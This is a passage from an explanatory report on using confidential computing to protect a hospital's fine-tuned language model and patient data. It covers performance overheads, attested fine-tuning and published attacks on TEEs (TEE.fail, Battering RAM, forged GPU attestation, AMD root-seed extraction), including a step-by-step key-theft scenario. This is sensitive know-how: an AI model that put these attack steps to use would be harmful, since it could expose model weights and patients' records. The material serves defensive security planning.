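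Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. The delay comes from communication, and during normal serving it comes mostly from many small messages, not from moving large amounts of data. To produce the next token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of short commands. Asad and Grunseid measured 3.45 microseconds per command normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, because each one has to pass through an encrypted channel. For a 9-billion-parameter model in vLLM, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step, which added

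185 × 12.25 microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

and lengthened each step from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds. Engineers can avoid most of this by recording the whole sequence in advance, so that one command makes the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The 34–39% loss has a related cause. Serving software normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait for the copy to finish. At the highest load tested, this raised the time per token from 5.48 to 8.28 milliseconds, so a 500-token letter would take 4.1 seconds instead of 2.7. Moving the copying to a separate worker process removed nearly all of the delay on a single GPU, but the standard serving programs did not yet include this change. The hospital should check whether its serving software includes it before renting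 extra GPUs.

Large transfers slow down far more, but they happen mainly when the model starts. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted PCIe speeds of 3.5 to about 10 gigabytes per second in different tests, compared with 51.6 without encryption. At those speeds, the hospital's 140-gigabyte model would take 14 to 40 seconds to load instead of about 3.

With several GPUs, encrypting NVLink causes a slowdown that software can't remove. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption made direct transfers between GPUs 11–18% slower, whereas it should run at nearly full speed according to a reply in another NVIDIA forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?* Since GPUs spend most of their time computing, the slower transfers reduced throughput by only about 3% when Asad and Grunseid served a large model on eight GPUs, and 1.5% on four.

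A TEE can protect a retrieval database too. Chrapek and colleagues ran a complete retrieval system, including its database, inside a confidential virtual machine on a CPU. The system ran 6–7% slower than normal.

### When the customer owns the machines

Confidential computing can also protect a model from the customer who runs it. For example, the hospital might let a partner clinic run its model on the clinic's own servers. If the clinic received an ordinary copy, any of its administrators could leak it, as an employee of Mistral's customer did. Instead, the hospital can send an encrypted adapter and a virtual machine image, and its key server releases the key only after checking the attestation reports.

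NVIDIA's threat model for this arrangement covers an administrator who reads the virtual machine's memory, takes weights from the disk, searches ordinary key stores or attaches a debugging tool. The clinic's staff could use the model but should not be able to copy it in any of these ways. If the partnership ended, the hospital could refuse to release the key the next time the model started.

The clinic also needs protection, because its patients' details would pass through a program that the hospital supplied. NVIDIA says its design does not stop a malicious image from the model's provider. The clinic can limit the danger by blocking all network connections except those to its own systems and the hospital's key server. NVIDIA suggests that the two sides agree on signed software, permitted connections, logging rules and the conditions for releasing the key. They don't normally have to share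 all their source code with each other, but the clinic could reasonably ask for an outside audit of a program that handles patient data.

Physical attacks are a bigger problem here than in the cloud. The clinic owns the server, so a dishonest administrator could work on it for weeks without getting past a cloud company's guards. The clinic could also query the model as often as it liked, unless the hospital built a rate limit into the approved program, where the clinic can't switch it off.

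### Fine-tuning inside a TEE

Protecting the finished adapter does little good if the operator can read the letters during training. For attested fine-tuning, the hospital encrypts the training file on its own premises, and its key server releases the key only to an approved training program in a TEE. The program decrypts the letters, trains the adapter, and encrypts every checkpoint and the final adapter before writing them to disk. The cloud therefore holds no readable copy outside the TEE that someone would later need to delete.

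This also makes it harder for an engineer to secretly add code that prints the letters to a log. The new code would change the program's hash, and the key server would not release the key until someone approved the new version.

Asad and Grunseid trained models of 41 and 43 billion parameters on eight B200 GPUs in confidential mode. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, consider it impractical to train large models entirely inside TEEs, because training needs much more memory than serving and a model may have to be spread over many devices, but that objection was fairer when TEEs existed mainly on CPUs. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, training was 11–13% slower at 16-bit precision and 24% slower with a compressed 8-bit format. At 13% slower, a 58-hour run like Erlangen's would take about 66 hours. They did not test adapters, which need less memory. With the base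 model stored at 4 bits, as Karacan and colleagues stored theirs, the hospital could train its adapter on a single GPU and avoid NVLink encryption, which caused the slowdown in these tests.

Jin and colleagues offer a different kind of assurance, which the hospital should not confuse with secrecy. Their system, AFTune, lets a customer check that a cloud company trained a model as agreed. It divides the training run into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The company records the numbers at the edges of each block and sends the customer their hashes, so that it can't alter them later. Afterwards the customer picks some blocks at random, and a TEE recalculates them and compares the results. If a share f of the blocks is wrong and the customer checks n of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

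1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

AFTune could reveal that a company had skipped part of the training or planted a backdoor. If 5% of the training blocks are wrong, 50 random checks have a 92% chance of finding at least one of them. But the training runs on ordinary hardware outside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the company can read all of the fine-tuning data.

### What an approved program can still reveal

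Attestation shows which program is running, but someone has to verify beforehand that the program doesn't leak confidential data. An approved program that writes prompts to an unencrypted log will still do so in a TEE that works correctly. A bug could also leak data. An attacker who used a flaw like the one Shi and colleagues exploited in vLLM would be running code inside the protected area, where the decrypted weights are held.

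The running program may differ from the source code that a customer has read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend reproducible builds, in which each party compiles the same source separately and checks that the results are identical. This check reveals tampering by a developer or by an attacker who has broken into the computer that compiles the code. They also advise leaving out every software library that the program doesn't need. A typical serving program depends on many libraries, and few hospitals could audit them all, so a hospital would probably have to rely on an open-source image that others have examined.

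The hospital also has to keep the list of approved hashes current. If the hash of an old version with a known flaw stays on the list, an attacker can start that version, obtain the key legitimately and then exploit the flaw. The hospital should remove the old version's hash as soon as it installs a security update. The key server should also refuse any TEE running in debug mode, which lets outsiders inspect the memory.

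Even if a TEE withstands the attacks that have broken others, it can't stop the model from revealing what it has memorised. If an answer contains a patient's phone number, the TEE encrypts and delivers that answer like any other. Membership tests and repeated sampling still work, and so does the timing leak if staff share a cache inside the TEE. An employee of the cloud company with a stolen hospital login could use these attacks too. Only the measures taken before and during training, and the limits on who may query the model, reduce this risk.

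### Why not compute on encrypted data?

With homomorphic encryption, the hospital would not have to trust the hardware. But Chrapek and colleagues say it can take up to 10,000 times as long as normal computation, and that recognising a single handwritten digit can take minutes. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a letter that now takes three seconds would take more than eight hours. Homomorphic encryption also doesn't show whether the operator has tampered with the calculation. Zero-knowledge proofs let a company prove that it ran the agreed model without revealing the weights. But Jin and colleagues cite a system that adds up to 15 minutes for each token from a 13-billion-parameter model, and the company would still see the prompts.

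## How confidential computing has been broken, and the repairs

Computing on encrypted data is too slow, so the hospital has to trust the hardware that keeps the cloud operator out. In 2025 researchers broke this protection with cheap devices attached to a server's memory. In 2026 others used only software to break it on one generation of AMD processors.

### How encrypted memory can leak

In a TEE's encrypted memory, the ciphertext of each 16-byte block depends on the key, the data and the block's physical address. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that including the address stops an attacker from moving encrypted data to another address. But the encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address again produces the same ciphertext.

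Suppose a program in the TEE uses one block to store whether the current patient has HIV, and someone watches that block while the program processes four letters. The ciphertexts below are invented and shortened.

| Letter | Data in the block | Deterministic encryption | Encryption that varies with every write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 7C41 | 7C41 |
| 2 | No | E902 | 05DA |
| 3 | No | E902 | B377 |
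| 4 | Yes | 7C41 | 91F0 |

With deterministic encryption, the watcher can see without the encryption key that patients 1 and 4 have the same answer. If the watcher knows that patient 1 has HIV, then patient 4 must have it too.

This works only when a block has few possible values. A block of the hospital's adapter holds eight 16-bit weights, which have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations, so nobody could compile a dictionary of their ciphertexts. Secret keys are an easier target because programs often process them a few bits at a time.

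The signature on an attestation report shows how. To sign, the processor picks a random one-time number k and combines it with its private key d:

s = (h + r·d) / k, and therefore d = (s·k − h) / r

Here h is a hash of the report, r and s are the two halves of the signature, and the arithmetic is modulo a fixed prime. Anyone who learns k can calculate the private key. If the signing program handles k four bits at a time, each step uses one of 16 entries in a table. An attacker who can match a step's ciphertext to its table entry learns four bits of k, so matching all 64 steps reveals a 256-bit k.

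### TEE.fail and Battering RAM

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Poster*, summarise TEE.fail, an attack that does this to real servers. They built an interposer, a circuit board that sits between a memory module and its socket and lets them record everything that passes. They built it for under $1,000 with second-hand equipment, tweezers and a soldering iron, whereas earlier work had put the cost at about $170,000.

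The interposer monitors only part of the server's memory, so the researchers changed the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on the module they were watching. An attacker therefore needs control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine, and a cloud company has both.

Researchers extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation reports from an Intel server with all current security updates. They also extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on a recent AMD server. AMD had added a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the host's software from reading a customer's encrypted memory, but it doesn't stop a device attached to the memory wires from doing so.

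Battering RAM tampers with memory traffic instead of recording it. KU Leuven, whose researchers worked on the attack, says its interposer costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts. When the attacker then flips a switch, the device redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls (The Hacker News, 2025). The attacker can also put old ciphertext back at its original address, and the processor accepts it because it is still valid there.

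The attack works because of the delay before the switch. An earlier attack, BadRAM (2024), used memory modules that misreported their size, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. AMD's firmware, for example, now checks at startup whether two addresses lead to the same memory. TU Graz's *Past the Perimeter* (2026), a talk abstract, explains that redirecting addresses on a running machine defeats these defences.

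| | TEE.fail | Battering RAM |
|---|---|---|
| Memory type | DDR5 | DDR4 |
| Intel products | SGX and TDX on 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon |
| AMD products | SEV-SNP, including on Zen 5 | SEV-SNP on DDR4 servers |
| What the attacker gets | Intel attestation keys; keys used by programs inside the TEE | Ability to read and write SGX memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory |

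SGX protects a single program, while TDX and SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. The Intel entries come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) and from Intel (2025), which describes the two attacks on older memory.

### Forged attestation for NVIDIA GPUs

Chuang and colleagues got two applications, one of them a web front end for a language model, to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running without any TEE protection. They did this by combining a forged Intel report with a genuine attestation report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not extract a key from an NVIDIA GPU or read its memory.

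A GPU's signature proves that a genuine GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere, but not that it is running the hospital's model. If only the CPU's report links the GPU to the model, someone who can forge that report can use an attestation from any genuine GPU in confidential mode. The demonstrated attack targeted applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running containers in Intel's TEEs, so other systems may check the link more strictly. The hospital should ask its supplier how the verifier confirms that the CPU and GPU are in the same machine.

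### A stolen key works anywhere

An attacker who breaks into one protected machine gets whatever secrets that machine holds. A stolen attestation key is worse because it can sign a false report about a program on any machine. An attack on the hospital might go like this:

1. The attacker buys an Intel server and extracts its attestation key at home.
2. The attacker copies the hospital's encrypted adapter from cloud storage, using a job at the cloud company or a stolen administrator account.
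3. When the hospital next starts its model, the attacker diverts the connection to an ordinary machine. That machine sends a forged report containing the hash of the approved program and a public key that belongs to the attacker.
4. The hospital's key server finds a valid signature and an approved hash, so it encrypts the adapter's key with the attacker's public key and sends it.
5. The attacker decrypts the adapter.

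If the hospital's web server accepts the same report, the attacker can read the doctors' requests too. The guards at the hospital's data centre could not prevent this, because the attacker never touched a machine there.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that extracting a key with TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail researchers then forged a report with nonsensical measurements, and Intel's standard verification still gave it the highest trust level. They tested the attack on their own equipment and non-production systems, so the results show that it works but not that anyone has used it to steal a model.

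### What Intel and AMD promise

Intel and AMD both exclude this kind of attack from what their products are meant to stop. Intel kept that position after TEE.fail and has told the researchers that it can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. AMD states in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

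In response to Battering RAM, Intel said that Total Memory Encryption – Multi-Key, a feature of some Xeon processors, can provide additional protection, according to SecurityWeek. The feature's integrity mode checks whether someone has altered the encrypted data. That check would not stop TEE.fail from extracting a key, because TEE.fail's interposer reads memory traffic without altering it.

Asad and colleagues argue that these attacks confirm that physical access belongs outside the threat model, and that whoever houses the hardware has to guard it. But they also point out that the company housing a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor. The customer therefore trusts the company not to open the machine while distrusting all the software the company runs on it.

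That has some justification, because an administrator can type a command alone, whereas attaching an interposer requires getting equipment past guards and cameras and working on a live server. But the promise is probably narrower than many customers expect. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes TEEs as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. That separation fails if the people who run the chip can also attach a $1,000 device to its memory.

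### Extracting AMD's root secret with software

A well-guarded data centre is a strong defence against physical attacks on the machines inside it, but Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, show that an attacker can attack one generation of AMD processors without touching the machine.

AMD regularly fixes flaws in the firmware that supports its TEEs. A customer needs to know that a server is running the fixed version, so AMD gives each version its own signing key. In simplified form, the chip calculates the seed for version v from a permanent root seed:

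seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root seed

H is a hash function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who breaks into firmware version 20 gets a seed that the chip has hashed 235 times. Hashing it once more gives the seed for version 19, but getting the seed for version 21 would require reversing H. An attacker who runs old, vulnerable firmware therefore can't pretend to run newer firmware unless they obtain the root seed.

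Shen and Qin obtained the seed from EPYC Milan, AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. They used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the chip's security processor, then exploited incomplete protection of the fuses that store it. With the seed, they could forge valid reports for every firmware version, including unreleased ones.

AMD replied that no action was necessary because the attack depends on the flaw it had already disclosed. This is unconvincing. AMD can't remove that flaw from existing chips, because it is in code fixed at manufacture. The 2021 fix gave newer firmware a different signing key, but an attacker who has the root seed can get that key too.

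The attacker needs full control of the host and the ability to change its firmware, which the server's remote management controller can provide. An operator's senior administrators may have both, and SEV-SNP is supposed to protect customers from them. So for Milan, the argument that physical security makes up for the weaknesses of TEEs no longer holds.

Newer AMD processors check the decrypted firmware in a way that blocks the first step of the attack, and Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on them. A cloud company could also detect someone changing firmware and restarting a server. The hospital should rent a newer processor and set its key server to refuse Milan chips, since a seed stolen from a Milan chip can't produce another chip's signature.

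Other software attacks don't need the root seed. When a virtual machine starts, the host gives it tables that describe the hardware, and these can contain code that the virtual machine's operating system runs. The BadAML attack uses such code to read and change protected memory. If attestation doesn't cover the tables, the customer's check still passes. According to the Ritual employee's review, Intel's TDX can measure the tables, but Google does not publish signed reference values for customers to compare with the measurements. A single insider with the right privileges could carry out this attack.

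### Proving where a machine is

Standard attestation identifies the program and the type of chip, but not where the machine is. Several proposals add evidence that the machine belongs to a known company, which would stop someone from passing off a server at home as one in a guarded data centre.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) combines the processor's report with one from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security component that records what software a machine started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the customer checks that both reports describe the same startup. This check should reveal an attacker who runs the program at home and forwards TPM requests to an honest cloud server.

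They assume that the cloud company won't physically tamper with its own machines, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain. They also assume that nobody can forge the processor's signature, but TEE.fail makes this possible. An attacker with a stolen Intel key could presumably rent a real cloud machine, obtain its TPM report and write matching values into a forged processor report. To prevent this, the customer would also have to check which chip signed the processor report.

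The guarantee is stronger when a customer rents a whole machine with a physical TPM than when the cloud company supplies a virtual one. The prototype runs on Intel machines at Google. AMD's SEV-SNP does not yet record enough about the running software for the full method to work.

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) uses the unique identifier of each processor with a TEE. The organisation that owns the machine signs a certificate containing this identifier. After the usual attestation checks, the customer compares the identifier in the certificate with the one in the attestation report. A key stolen from another server fails this test because the manufacturer's certificates tie each key to its own chip.

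In Sakurai's tests, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds, while obtaining a TPM report took 300 to 550. TEE Anchor works with both Intel and AMD processors. Intel's own version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, covers only Intel processors. AMD offers cloud companies a signing key that ties reports to the company that holds it.

TEE Anchor assumes that the organisation guards its machines and certifies only those it controls. It therefore does not protect against an employee who attaches an interposer to a certified server. It would also fail if an administrator used the software attack on a certified Milan server, because the forged reports would carry the right identifier. Sakurai expects attestation to reveal known firmware flaws, but an attacker with the root seed can claim to run any firmware version.

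The hospital can't easily certify rented machines itself, because the cloud company decides which machines the hospital gets. At the time of the Ritual employee's review, Microsoft's Azure supplied a signed statement that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google then had no equivalent for ordinary confidential virtual machines using TDX or SEV-SNP. AWS signs the attestation for its Nitro system, but Nitro lacks the memory encryption of a hardware TEE, so it offers no protection from an AWS insider with physical access.

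The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project, keeps a public register of chips and their locations. Members may have to visit a machine to verify it, and a majority must approve each addition. This spreads trust over several organisations but takes much more work than signing a certificate.

### New encryption and revoked keys

Varying the ciphertext with every write would remove the weakness behind TEE.fail. Intel's earlier SGX for consumer PCs did this, but it supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. Intel gave up this protection so that servers could encrypt up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that combining the protection with that much encrypted memory needs more research, and Sakurai does not expect a hardware fix soon. Such a fix would protect only new processors, so a cloud company would have to replace its servers.

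Revoking a stolen key is quicker, but someone has to notice the theft first, and an interposer leaves no trace in the attestation report. With TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke its certificate for a machine without waiting for Intel or AMD. The owner of an Intel server can also reset it to give it a new identity, which endorsements of the old identity will not match.

A reset can't change the root seed in a Milan chip's fuses, so customers would have to refuse that chip permanently. Revocation also can't recover an adapter that the attacker has already decrypted.

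### What the hospital can still rely on

Confidential computing works best against a curious administrator at the cloud company, who sees only encrypted data. On older AMD processors, an administrator could still look for repeated ciphertext without any special device. The hospital should therefore require ciphertext hiding, which appears in the attestation report. It should also check that attestation covers the hardware tables. Another reason to avoid Milan chips is that Shen and Qin published their attack code, so an administrator no longer has to discover the attack.

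Confidential computing is much weaker against a determined insider. TEE.fail supports Habryka's argument that a moderately skilled team at a cloud company could read Anthropic's weights, because the attack is cheap and uses widely available parts. The paper doesn't show that such a team could work unnoticed in a commercial data centre.

The insider could also steal a private key from the hospital's protected program without attacking the attestation system. Chuang and colleagues extracted an application's private key directly from an SGX enclave, which gave them the master key of a blockchain network. The hospital's program likewise holds a private key, which it uses to receive the adapter's key. If the interposer is on the hospital's own rented server, a certificate for the chip or the building will still be correct, so checking it won't detect the attack.

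The hospital can make such an attack harder by keeping its key server offline between planned starts, accepting only chips it has approved, and investigating any unexpected request for the key. These measures don't stop someone who has prepared the right machine in advance. The hospital's best protection in that case is to have kept identifiers and data from the most sensitive clinics out of the adapter, though the doctors' prompts would still be exposed.

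A state that can order the cloud company to cooperate doesn't need to smuggle in a device. The Ritual employee's review cites US national security letters, which can forbid a company to tell its customer about the demand. They are a poor example because they cover certain records and not the content of communications, but other secret US orders can reach content. The review also suggests that a state could compel Intel or AMD to hand over keys for individual chips, though it calls this speculative.

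Confidential computing does offer some protection against forced disclosure. Dionna Glaze, who worked on it at Google, argues that its purpose is to make such disclosure too difficult technically. A company that can't read a customer's data can't simply copy it for the police. But if a state can command the operator's engineers, change the firmware and enter the building, the hospital shouldn't expect a TEE to stop it.

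Few hospitals need to plan for attackers at the top of RAND's scale. One that treats dissidents or senior officials might, and it should keep those patients' letters out of the training data and off rented machines. Running a smaller model on its own servers would mean not relying on a cloud company, but the hospital would still have to obey its own country's courts.
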